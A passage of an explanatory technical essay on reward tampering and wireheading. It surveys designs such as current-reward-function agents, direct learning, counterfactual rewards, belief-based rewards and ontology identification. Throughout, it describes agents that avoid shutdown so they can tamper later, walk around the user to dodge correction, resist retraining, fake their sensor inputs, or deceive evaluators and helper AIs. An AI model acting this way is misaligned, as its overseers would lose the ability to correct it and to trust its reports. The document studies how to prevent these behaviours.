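Other variables may become instrumental goals because tampering depends on them. For example, an agent must still be running to tamper later, so a diagram would show a path from whether it is running, through tampering, to the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that even the possibility of later tampering would give a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

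### Optimising the current reward function

One could try to lock or encrypt the reward function, but Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most defences. They prefer to change the objective so that the agent has no reason to try. One way to do this goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the sum of future rewards $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, where each state gets its reward from whatever function is in place at the time. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises the sum of

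$$R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$$

The agent scores every possible future it imagines with its current reward function. This removes the direct path from its action through later reward functions to its objective. The agent might do better if its current function were easier to satisfy, but that function was already in place before the agent chose its action.

An agent that plans with its current reward function must be able to apply that function to states it has only imagined. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested such an agent in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using an earlier version of the gridworld in which the agent could push a word to change which objects earned reward. They trained separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds the agent would deliver, and the current rule determined which estimate it maximised. A standard learner soon learned to push the word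 and collect the more plentiful rocks. It got more observed reward than the current-reward-function agent but did much worse at its task of collecting diamonds.

The agent's objective can now change from one step to the next, which creates a new difficulty. The agent might spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend ten more pushing them out. How it handles such changes depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

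An agent that plans around later changes works backwards from the last step. It works out what it would do under each possible later reward function and then chooses its present action accordingly. This creates an indirect path:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

Changing the later reward function would change the agent's later action, and therefore the reward that the present function assigns. This gives the agent a reason to preserve its present function. In the gridworld, it walks around the user to avoid correction. This counts as tampering under the designer's conditions, even though the agent never changes a setting. The agent also serves the user worse than the standard agent, which at least delivers the diamond.

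An agent that ignores later changes to its reward function plans as if its present function will guide all its later choices. Later functions then have no effect on its objective, so it does not try to protect or alter them. It crosses the user's tile because that is the shortest route, and the user's correction makes it gather diamonds. This result depends on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

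Which agent is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the objective or about being unable to make deliberate ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes to its objective, while some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account when planning.

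These results rest on assumptions about the reward function, which appear in the diagrams as missing arrows.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read the function. The agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The reward must be *state-based*, meaning that the reward for a step depends on the state and not on which reward function is installed at that step. This condition would fail if, for instance, a designer added a bonus for every step on which the newest version of the function was running. The agent would then have a reason to influence updates.

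If the agent plans around later changes, the function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't need this assumption, since it plans as if it will never see the later functions.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Another way to remove the incentive is to base the objective on something the agent cannot influence. The intended reward function is an obvious candidate, but the agent has to learn that function from evidence it might corrupt.

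Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an early version of this idea in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes one action, ends up in a state $s$ and receives a reward $r$, which it treats as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$. It has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive the reward $r$ in state $s$, whether or not its sensor is honest. $C(u)$ is its belief about the utility function, which implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ of each reward if the sensor is honest.

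Treating reward as evidence about the utility function does not by itself prevent reward tampering. Suppose a chess program can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1 and probability 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. Now suppose it considers losing on purpose and rigging its sensor to report 1. Only the second utility function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the program would then give that function probability 1. It therefore values the plan at 1 and chooses it over the neutral position. In general, only utility functions that assign the state exactly the reward received remain possible after the update, so the agent values every action as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

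Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions that lead only to states where

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

The chess program assigns probability 1/3 to receiving a reward of 1 after a loss if its sensor is intact, but probability 1 if it has rigged the sensor. Because these probabilities differ, it is not allowed to rig the sensor. Losing without rigging it has an expected utility of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

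The restriction works because the agent can no longer expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. By Bayes' rule, a reward $r$ multiplies the agent's belief in $u$ by $C(r \mid s, u)/C(r \mid s)$, where the numerator is the probability of that reward if $u$ is right. The average of this factor weights each reward by $B(r \mid s)$, which equals the denominator under the restriction, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum of the numerators over all possible rewards, which is 1, so the belief in $u$ does not change on average.

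The value the agent assigns to an action then depends on the states the action leads to and the agent's current beliefs about $u$, not on the reward signal. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to open the fridge should not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

One test of this used a toy model with five situations and four sensor conditions: one honest, one reversed and two stuck at a fixed value. A reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at the highest value. Under most parameter settings, only states with an honest sensor were permissible for the restricted agent.

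One advantage is that nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering. But the two sets of beliefs must agree wherever the sensor works properly, and someone may have to identify some states where it does to ensure this. Two such states were enough in the toy model, which had ten possible utility functions. The test can also miss a broken sensor. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 would pass in the neutral chess position, where the expected reward is 0. The proof covers only a single action and reward.

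### Direct learning

Direct learning extends this approach to many steps. The agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, where $\Theta^R_*$ is the intended reward function. This function is fixed but hidden, and the agent learns about it from data the user provides. No path leads from the agent's actions to $\Theta^R_*$, so the agent cannot tamper with it.

The agent can still influence the user's data, but the data affect its objective only through its own later actions. By the rule about information, its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. Suppose the agent in the gridworld thinks the user wants rocks with probability 2/3 and diamonds with probability 1/3. If it gathers the two rocks without asking, it expects 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 per step. If it visits the user first, it expects 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so it goes to the user. It would learn nothing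 by flipping a setting itself, provided it knows that the setting flips regardless of what the user wants.

That proviso is the main weakness. The agent interprets data using a likelihood, the probability of each piece of data given the intended reward function and what the agent has done. In the model, the agent never observes the intended function, so it cannot learn the likelihood from experience, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal is to assume that users pursue what they want more or less rationally. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has corrupted. An agent that attributed every change in the settings to the user would mistake its own changes for the user's instructions.

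Direct learning also needs versions of the earlier assumptions, applied to the user's data. The data must be private, which fails if other people hear the user's instructions and act on them. They must be informative only about the task, but people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. Learning what a user wants may therefore also reveal where things are, which could give the agent another reason to seek data. Finally, the rewards must not depend on the data themselves, as they would if the user disliked answering questions.

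Even when the assumptions hold, an agent that wants information can cause harm, for example by forcefully interrogating the user. With a bad likelihood, it may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The design is also easy to implement incorrectly. A programmer might have the agent form a best guess from the data so far and score all its plans with that guess. That agent would ignore later changes to its objective and have no reason to visit the user. A direct learner has to account for what it would learn in each imagined future.

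### Counterfactual reward functions

A counterfactual agent does not need to interpret corrupted data, because it uses the reward function that would have been implemented if it had followed a safe policy. The designer chooses this policy, which should have little influence on the user. The agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \tilde{\Theta}^R_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state its real actions lead to and $\tilde{\Theta}^R_t$ is the reward function the safe policy would have led to. Its real actions cannot affect $\tilde{\Theta}^R_t$, so it cannot change the function that scores it by manipulating the user or the settings.

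In the gridworld, the safe policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the settings would reward diamonds if it followed this policy, so it gathers diamonds whatever the real settings are. Under the same assumptions as before (a private, uninformative and state-based reward function), its only instrumental goal for the real settings is to make them more informative about the counterfactual ones. If the real settings were not private, it could have other reasons to change them, such as impressing someone who reads them.

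The designer doesn't have to specify a likelihood if the agent can learn how users make corrections and if users would make them in the same way under the safe policy. The second condition can fail. Suppose the user discovers that diamonds in the goal area block a door and changes the settings to penalise them. Under the safe policy no diamond would have moved, so the user would not have discovered the problem and the settings would still reward diamonds. The agent would therefore ignore the user's correction, even though it was a good one.

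Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these learning methods with an agent that is indifferent to changes in the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a rule that returns the currently implemented reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### When the input is false

All of these designs concern the reward function. None of them by itself removes the path for input tampering:

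$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

In a variant of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles near it, and its reward function is calculated from the same view. Visiting one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and visiting another adds a fake rock. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. An agent that optimised its current reward function could do the same, because that function would still count the fake diamonds.

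The incentive is weaker when the agent also uses the same observations to navigate, because fake diamonds make them less useful. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this restraint. Everitt and colleagues propose basing reward on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the state, instead of on its latest observation.

The definition of input tampering also depends on a choice about what the observation should track. Holding a photograph in front of a camera doesn't change how the camera works, but it changes how the camera's image relates to the diamonds. To classify this as input tampering, someone has to specify that the diamonds are the relevant part of the state.

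### Who decides what counts as tampering?

Armstrong (2019) objects in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that this choice can never come from the model alone. *Defining AI wireheading* describes the typical case as an AI that takes control of a measuring system instead of improving the property it measures. But if people really want the score itself, as they might in a contest between two AI systems, controlling the measurement is no longer a failure.

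How the settings are labelled seems to affect some conclusions more than others. In the gridworld, the path from the agent's action through the settings to the reward exists under any label, but the label affects whether that path is a problem. A designer who wanted the agent to treat the settings as bonus squares would keep the path, while one who wanted diamonds would remove it. The designer has to make that choice, and using the diagram requires stating it.

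The arrows in a causal diagram can be wrong. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its method requires knowing the causal structure and doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. It also notes that many of the relationships follow from the system's design. That helps with modelling a reward program, but much less with predicting how a user will react to an unfamiliar action.

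Researchers have tried to replace some of the modeller's judgement with tests. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives algorithms for identifying which variables in a causal model are an agent's decisions and objectives. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply this idea to a neural network trained on human feedback. If the network were retrained with different feedback, its internal workings would adapt, but the way those workings produce behaviour would stay the same, so the internal workings are the decision. This identifies the decision within a chosen set of variables, but not what the people giving the feedback want.

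Those people are often on the path too, because they have to see an agent's work before judging it, and the work can influence their judgement. Ward and colleagues point out that a helper AI that warns the person about errors may make deception harder, but it leaves the path in place and gives the agent an incentive to deceive the helper as well. They suggest a path-specific objective. When the agent calculates how an action affects the user's preferences, it substitutes some default action for its real one, so it gets no credit for changing them. Unlike a penalty for influencing the user, this gives the agent no reason to stop the user from developing new interests. The objective still requires someone to model how the user's preferences form.

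In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reduce the need to identify the reward process by training each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove that, when choosing an action, the agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The designer therefore doesn't have to specify which later variables are cameras and which are part of the task. In a gridworld, an ordinary learner blocked a camera so that it could score twice, but an agent trained with this method did not block it.

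This protection also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The agent's action still affects the objective through the overseer's approval, so the agent may have an incentive to make a bad action look promising. If the overseer bases approval on what happened afterwards, the incentive for longer schemes can return.

### What feedback cannot settle

None of these designs guarantees that feedback points to the intended goal, even when nobody tampers with it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to prove a version of this for AI systems that answer questions. The researchers want an agent that reports what it believes, even about variables its developers cannot observe. Training can reward only what an evaluator can judge, so the diagram has no direct arrow from a hidden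 variable to the training objective.

One of their examples is an agent that learns to say whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's judgements as feedback. If every judgement in training is right, an agent that reports its own belief about the code and an agent that predicts the engineer's judgement would give the same answers and earn the same reward. Their answers would differ later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

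Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator never errs in training but would err somewhere else, a training method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This holds for any method that doesn't favour one agent over another when both perform optimally throughout training. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator.

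The same problem could arise with rocks and diamonds if the user cannot tell diamonds from cut glass and no glass appears in training. "Gather diamonds" and "gather what the user would take for diamonds" would then fit all the feedback equally well. A direct learner would choose between them based on the prior and the likelihood that the designer supplies. A counterfactual agent would correctly predict that the user would mistake the glass for diamonds and approve of it.

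The theorem shows that feedback cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show how often training would produce a simulator. It also does not rule out methods that favour honest agents for some reason other than their answers, for example by inspecting a network's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such inspection to provide feedback, but do not offer a solution. In Ward and colleagues' analysis, such feedback creates another path to the objective, which gives the agent an incentive to disguise its reasoning.

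## Can an agent have goals about the world beyond its inputs?

An agent can pursue a goal about the outside world even though it learns about that world only through its inputs. But its designer has to stop scoring the inputs themselves and define the goal in terms of whatever model the agent has learned, which nobody has a general method for doing.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that watches a video stream and gets reward only when smiling human faces appear in it. An agent very good at collecting reward would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there.

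A better camera makes this trick harder, but the agent still has the same reason to try it. Soares argues that such an agent achieves the designer's real goal only if doing so is the easiest way to produce the right inputs, and designers are bad at guessing what will be easiest. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a genetic search program that was meant to design an oscillating circuit. It found a design that used the tracks on its own circuit board as a radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

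Soares concludes that most goals cannot be specified in terms of observations. People want things like money, efficient flight patterns or flourishing humans, so we have to judge an agent by what happened and not only by what it saw. This is clearly right about goals scored on the current picture alone, such as "see smiling faces", but less clearly right about goals that can draw on everything the agent has done and seen.

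### Scoring the whole history

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function $U$ that gives a number to each complete history. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{h_m} P(h_m)\, U(h_m)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which $U$ adds up the rewards. *Universal agents and utility functions* compares those rewards to bars on a screen. AIXI acts to make the bars as high as possible, but it can't connect them to any pattern in the environment. Once $U$ replaces the rewards, the percept doesn't need to include one.

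For the agent with the camera, $U$ could just count the steps on which faces appear, and the photograph would work as well as before. But $U$ can also depend on earlier steps. If the agent picked up a photograph and held it to the lens, those actions are in the history, and $U$ can assign every such history a score of 0.

Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with access to the whole history is enough, in principle, to prevent input tampering, where an agent corrupts the information its reward function receives. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the function can check whether the agent has followed that policy so far and give reward only if it has. In their gridworld, where an agent can stick fake diamonds onto its own field of view, the function would reward only an agent that took one step up, then stepped to the right, and then stopped.

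Everitt and colleagues accept that this is impractical, since a designer who could write down the right policy could just install it. A useful function would have to identify success however the agent achieved it. The assumption that a reliable policy exists is also not trivial, because in a random or unfamiliar environment such a policy usually requires observations that carry some information about the task.

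A reward maximiser whose reward program computed $U$ would behave like Dewey's agent as long as nobody could interfere with the program. But a reward maximiser can gain by replacing the program, and the original program can no longer lower its reward afterwards. Dewey's agent gains nothing that way because, like the current-reward-function agent, it scores every future with its present $U$.

Dewey also considered agents that are unsure which utility function is right. Such an agent scores a history by averaging the utilities that the candidate functions assign to it, weighting each by the candidate's probability given that history. The designer has to specify how those probabilities depend on the history.

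### Scoring a model of the world

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should first infer a model of the environment from its history, and then compute utility from the variables in that model. The cleaning robot's utility would depend on the floor and not on the sensor reading.

Hibbard illustrates the idea with his own motives. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his relationships with his wife and others close to him, and he predicts from his model of the world that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

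Suppose an ordinary year gives him a reward signal of 1 and a year on the drug gives 10. He assigns a utility of 1 to a year in which he is healthy and close to his family, and 0 to a year on the drug, when he would be neither. Over ten years, the total reward is 100 with the drug and 10 without it, so a reward maximiser takes it. The total utility is 0 with the drug and 10 without it, so an agent with Hibbard's kind of utility refuses. Both agents predict the same future, including the pleasure, and the second also predicts that its later self would be glad to have taken the drug. That prediction doesn't affect its choice, because its present utility function gives no weight to the later self's gladness.

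For the same reason, a robot that knew one of its actions covered the dust sensor would choose to sweep instead. It would still use the sensor's readings as evidence about the floor, but it would expect a covered sensor to provide none.

Hibbard acknowledges that all of this requires an accurate model, but says that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

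This reply works for mistakes that lead to bad predictions, because an agent that survives them can correct its model. It works less well for the robot with the dirty sensor window. If that robot believes it is cleaning the floor, all its predictions still come true, so nothing it observes will correct that belief.

### Scoring the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal into what they call belief-based rewards. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps a summary of its history, called a belief state, which it uses to predict future observations. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the hidden states, or the internal state of a neural network. With belief-based rewards, the reward function takes the belief state as its input instead of the latest observation, so observations matter only because they keep the agent's beliefs accurate.

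The reward function has to match the way the beliefs are encoded. Suppose the cleaning robot's belief state is a pair of numbers, and the reward function reads the first as the probability that the floor is clean. A robot that is 90% sure the floor is clean has the belief state (0.9, 0.1) and gets a reward of 0.9. If further training swaps the two positions, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward falls to 0.1, although nothing in the room has changed. The robot would now get more reward for believing the floor is dirty.

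An agent that considers future changes to its predictive model when planning may try to prevent them, for example by resisting further training, just as it may with changes to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores these changes when planning has no incentive to prevent them, provided that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

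Such an agent avoids input tampering as long as the reward function interprets its beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent might find a belief state that the function misinterprets and steer itself into it. If the agent leaves its predictive model alone, the relationship between the state of the world and the agent's beliefs is stable, so at least the correct interpretation doesn't change.

The beliefs must also include the things the designer cares about, and training may not ensure this. A model trained to predict observations needs to track the floor's condition only if some future observation could reveal it. The gridworld with fake diamonds meets this requirement. The agent's view starts out accurate, and trying to add a fifth fake clears away all the fakes, so a good predictor has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. If the fakes were permanent and nothing else depended on the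 real diamonds, the model could lose track of them without its predictions getting worse.

The designer can discourage the agent from blocking its own observations by rewarding it only when it believes, with enough confidence, that the task is complete. The agent can't reach that confidence without those observations.

A belief state never contains more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can express any task that a belief-based one can. Beliefs are more convenient, because the agent has already extracted what matters from a long history.

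### The case for keeping the interface

If belief-based rewards are history-based rewards in a more convenient form, the black-box model may need only a better objective. A reader called benjyhirsch made this case in the comments on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), the post in which Soares, under the username So8res, announced his paper on the forum LessWrong.

The agent, benjyhirsch pointed out, must in the end choose its actions using only the information in its observations. A designer's values may depend on facts the agent can't see, but the agent can only act on an approximation of them. One may as well define the agent's values to be that approximation. The comment proposes a value function $V$ that takes the history so far and returns the reward for the latest step. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence then becomes a measure of how well an agent $A$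 serves a given $V$:

$$\sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M \rangle} \sum_t V(\text{history of } A \text{ and } M \text{ up to step } t)$$

Here $M$ is an environment and $\langle M \rangle$ is its length in bits as a program. The environment still takes in actions and returns observations. Under many choices of $V$, the agents with the highest scores would take over their own inputs. benjyhirsch thinks this shows that those values are wrong, not that the agents are ineffective.

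The formal part of this argument is correct, and one can prove it. Let $\omega$ stand for a possible world, including everything the agent cannot see, and let $G(\omega, h)$ be how good that world is if the history is $h$. The agent starts with a probability $P(\omega)$ for each world. Now define a utility over histories as the average goodness of the worlds that might lie behind them:

$$U(h) = \sum_\omega P(\omega \mid h)\, G(\omega, h)$$

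Under any policy $\pi$, the probability of being in world $\omega$ and getting history $h$ is $P^\pi(h)\,P(\omega \mid h)$. Summing over everything gives

$$\sum_{\omega, h} P^\pi(h)\, P(\omega \mid h)\, G(\omega, h) = \sum_h P^\pi(h)\, U(h)$$

The left side is the expected goodness of the world, and the right side is the expected utility of the history. The two are equal for every policy, so an agent that maximises $U$ makes the same choices as one that cares about the world directly. (The policy doesn't affect $P(\omega \mid h)$, because it contributes the same factor to a history's probability in every world.)

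Suppose the robot's second action covers the sensor in world A and runs a better vacuum in world B, each world has probability 1/2, and $G$ is the number of days with a clean floor out of 100. Without a camera, the second action is worth 0.5 a day and sweeping is worth 0.8, so the robot sweeps every day and expects 80 clean days. If it could mount a camera that shows the floor, it would try the second action once and then use whichever action worked better. It would expect 0.5 clean days from the trial and an average of 0.9 a day for the remaining 99 days, or 89.6 in total. The robot would therefore give up as many as nine clean days to get the camera. A robot that maximised observed reward would give up nothing for it, since it would choose the second action every day anyway.

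The robot that maximises $U$ has the usual interface, and its objective depends only on its history. Yet it seeks out information about the floor, and if it learns that it has been covering the sensor, it stops. In any practical sense, it has a goal about the floor. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by whether their utility applies to the environment, their internal state or their observations, and notes that many toy agents fit more than one of these descriptions. The overlap seems to be wider than that, because the equation above lets one rewrite any goal about the environment as a goal about histories, given a set of initial beliefs.

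In his reply, So8res agreed that the agent has to decide based on its observations and initial beliefs, but he objected that benjyhirsch's proposal leaves the difficult part to $V$. To reward an agent for making diamonds, $V$ would have to infer the likely state of the outside world from observations and then measure how much diamond that world contains. So8res called this "most of an AGI" rather than a value function.

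The disagreement is therefore about where the possible worlds should be described. In the comment, benjyhirsch conceded that the proposal only shifts this burden onto the definition of values. To write $U$, someone has to describe a set of possible worlds in enough detail for $G$ to score them. A black-box model can use $U$ once it has been written, but it doesn't supply these descriptions, because $\mu$ gives only the probabilities of percepts.

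Even with better values, $U$ gives two worlds the same number if they produce the same history, however different the worlds are. Without the camera, the robot expects 80 clean days in both worlds, although in world B it could have had 100. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, had already complained that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives and not the parts of the world it can't observe. An agent with the utility $U$ does care about those parts, but it can act on them only as far as its evidence and initial beliefs allow.

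### Hypotheses that stop predicting

In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter generalised AIXI from maximising reward to maximising any "continuous" utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events affect the utility less and less the further in the future they are. One reason they did this was that a reward maximiser might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it, so it would be useful to let people specify the goal instead.

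Some restriction of this kind is necessary because otherwise there may be no best policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$. It should take the action eventually, but it would always get slightly more by waiting one more step.

A less obvious difficulty is that AIXI's hypotheses include programs that print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI can't exclude them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. When the objective is a sum of rewards that are never negative, the standard definition adds up the rewards that arrived before the percepts stopped. With a general utility function, the designer has to decide what utility to assign to a history that stops early.

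The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. The designer then assigns utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to say the hypothesis provides no information about what comes next. Any continuation is then possible, and they calculate the agent's expected utility as if the worst one would happen.

The choice between these interpretations can reverse a decision. In their "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $i$ has weight $1/2^i$. Choosing action 1 every time is worth

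$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$$

If an ending means death, choosing action 2 every time is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \dots\right) = \tfrac23$$

so the agent prefers action 1. Now treat the ending as ignorance. The lowest reward this environment ever gives is 1, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 at every later step. The interaction stops at step $i$ with probability $1/2^i$, and rewards of 1 from that step onwards are worth $1/2^{i-1}$. Together these add another 2/3, which brings the value of action 2 to 4/3, and the agent prefers it. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would be worth nothing and the two interpretations would agree.

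Under the death interpretation, an agent whose rewards are always negative does better if the interaction ends, and Jarryd Martin and others showed in 2016 that such agents can behave suicidally. Under the other interpretation, ending the interaction doesn't help the agent, because it assumes that the worst possible rewards will follow.

In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about this work, Wyeth doubts that anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. Treating the missing probability as ignorance also has a technical advantage, since a program can often approximate the resulting values from below. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

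Their work shows that the theory of universal agents does not depend on a reward signal. But it takes the utility function as given, so it does not answer Soares's objection to benjyhirsch.

### Finding diamonds in a model

Soares illustrates the remaining problem with a goal that seems easy to define. The agent should produce as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. This goal avoids any argument about human values, and the designer only has to count the right atoms in each future the agent considers.

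AIXI considers futures by running programs that turn actions into percepts. We can read what such a program prints, because the output has the same format as the camera's signal. But no general rule tells us how to read its working memory. A program that predicts the camera very well may be tracking every atom in the room, yet nothing in it need carry the label "carbon", and an equally good program could store the same facts in a completely different way. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model that someone else, or a learning algorithm, has built. (An ontology here is the set of things that a model treats as existing.)

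The designer could avoid the problem by rewarding pictures of diamonds, but that leads back to the photograph in front of the lens.

Another option is to restrict the agent to hypotheses in which carbon atoms are basic, labelled objects. Diamond is then easy to count, but none of the hypotheses fits the real world directly, because real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. The simplest remaining explanation of a quantum experiment might be a huge computer, built from these basic atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. An agent that believed this would try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe containing the computer. It would not care about the diamonds we know, because in its model they are only simulated.

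One could also define the utility function for every possible program in advance, so that the correct program would already have a score. A comment on *Save the princess*, a post about utility functions for AIXI, argues that this works if AIXI's assumptions are literally true, so that the agent has unlimited power and the environment is computable. It is more reasonable to assume that the environment is at least as complex as the agent, in which case the true environment may not be among the programs that have scores.

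One compromise would be to restrict the agent to causal models, which represent objects and what affects them. The designer could then define diamonds as whatever caused the pictures of diamonds in the agent's past. But every picture has a chain of causes, from the diamond through the light to the camera's chip, and the agent cannot tell from past pictures which link the designer meant. Cohen and colleagues identified the same ambiguity for reward, where an agent cannot distinguish a message from the thing it refers to.

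Even the definition of diamond becomes less clear as the agent learns more physics. Some carbon atoms, for example, have two more neutrons than most, which makes them heavier, but they form the same bonds. Someone who wrote "carbon" before learning about neutrons hadn't decided whether the heavier atoms should count, so an agent that finds them needs a decision that the original definition doesn't provide.

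### Translating a goal between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt at a general method. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its model of the world and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. A utility function defined on percepts would avoid the crisis, because the percepts stay the same, but de Blanc rejects this for much the same reason as Soares. De Blanc instead proposes that the designer write a utility function for a simple model that people understand, and that a fixed procedure translate it into any model the agent adopts later.

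The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a model gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and each state has a probability of producing each observation. The translation is a function $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state $s$ is the expected value of $U$ under $\phi(s)$.

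To choose $\phi$, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give an answer close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' observations should also match. A program adjusts the translations step by step to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

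In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs was as follows.

| Cell in the five-cell model | Corresponding cell in the four-cell model |
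|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 1/2 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, as most people would expect.

Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation gives the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would stand one step from the right end. That is correct if the designer chose the third cell because it was one step from the right end, but wrong if the reason was that it was two steps from the left end. The old model did not record the reason, so no translation could recover it.

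The paper describes its method as ad hoc and restricted to one class of models. The calculation is not feasible for large models, and the agent's sensors and motors have to stay the same. De Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others.

A more serious limit follows from one of the method's basic requirements. The translation may depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states, and if the structures are identical it must match them state for state. For example, a robot's model might have two states, a dusty floor and a clean floor, with the clean floor as the goal. Its designer then installs a more accurate model, in which sweeping only shakes a film off the sensor's window. This model also has two states, a filmed window and a clear window, with a dirty floor in both, and all the probabilities are the same as before.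 Only the labels distinguish the clean floor from the clear window, and de Blanc excludes labels. The translation therefore matches the two states, and the robot goes on shaking the film off its window with its goal apparently intact.

A less ambitious approach is to leave diamonds and floors unidentified and check only whether the model predicts good readings for the usual reason. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes work on this approach at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. During training, a model predicts coherent sensor readings because the sensors reflect a coherent world. If somebody feeds the sensors a convincing fake, the readings are coherent because that person designed them to be. The model's predictions might look equally good in both cases, but they would come from different mechanisms inside it. Detecting that difference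 would not require identifying which part of the model represents the diamond. It would require sensors that worked properly during training. If the robot's window had been dirty from the first day, for example, shaking off the film would be the usual reason for a "clean" reading.

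## What happens when the agent is part of the environment?

When an agent is part of its environment, the two can affect each other in ways that a record of actions and percepts leaves out. The agents discussed so far, including one that covers its own sensor, have influenced the world mainly through their actions and learned about it through their percepts. A real cleaning robot also heats up and drains its battery while it plans, and a power cut can stop it halfway through a calculation. The program that computes its reward may run on the same chip as the control program that chooses its actions. If a long calculation by the control program makes the reward program miss a sensor reading, the robot's reward depends on how much it computes as well as on its actions.

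### Alexei and Emmy

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alexei is playing a video game. He affects it only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so the game is a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head and is uncertain only about which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is this kind of agent.

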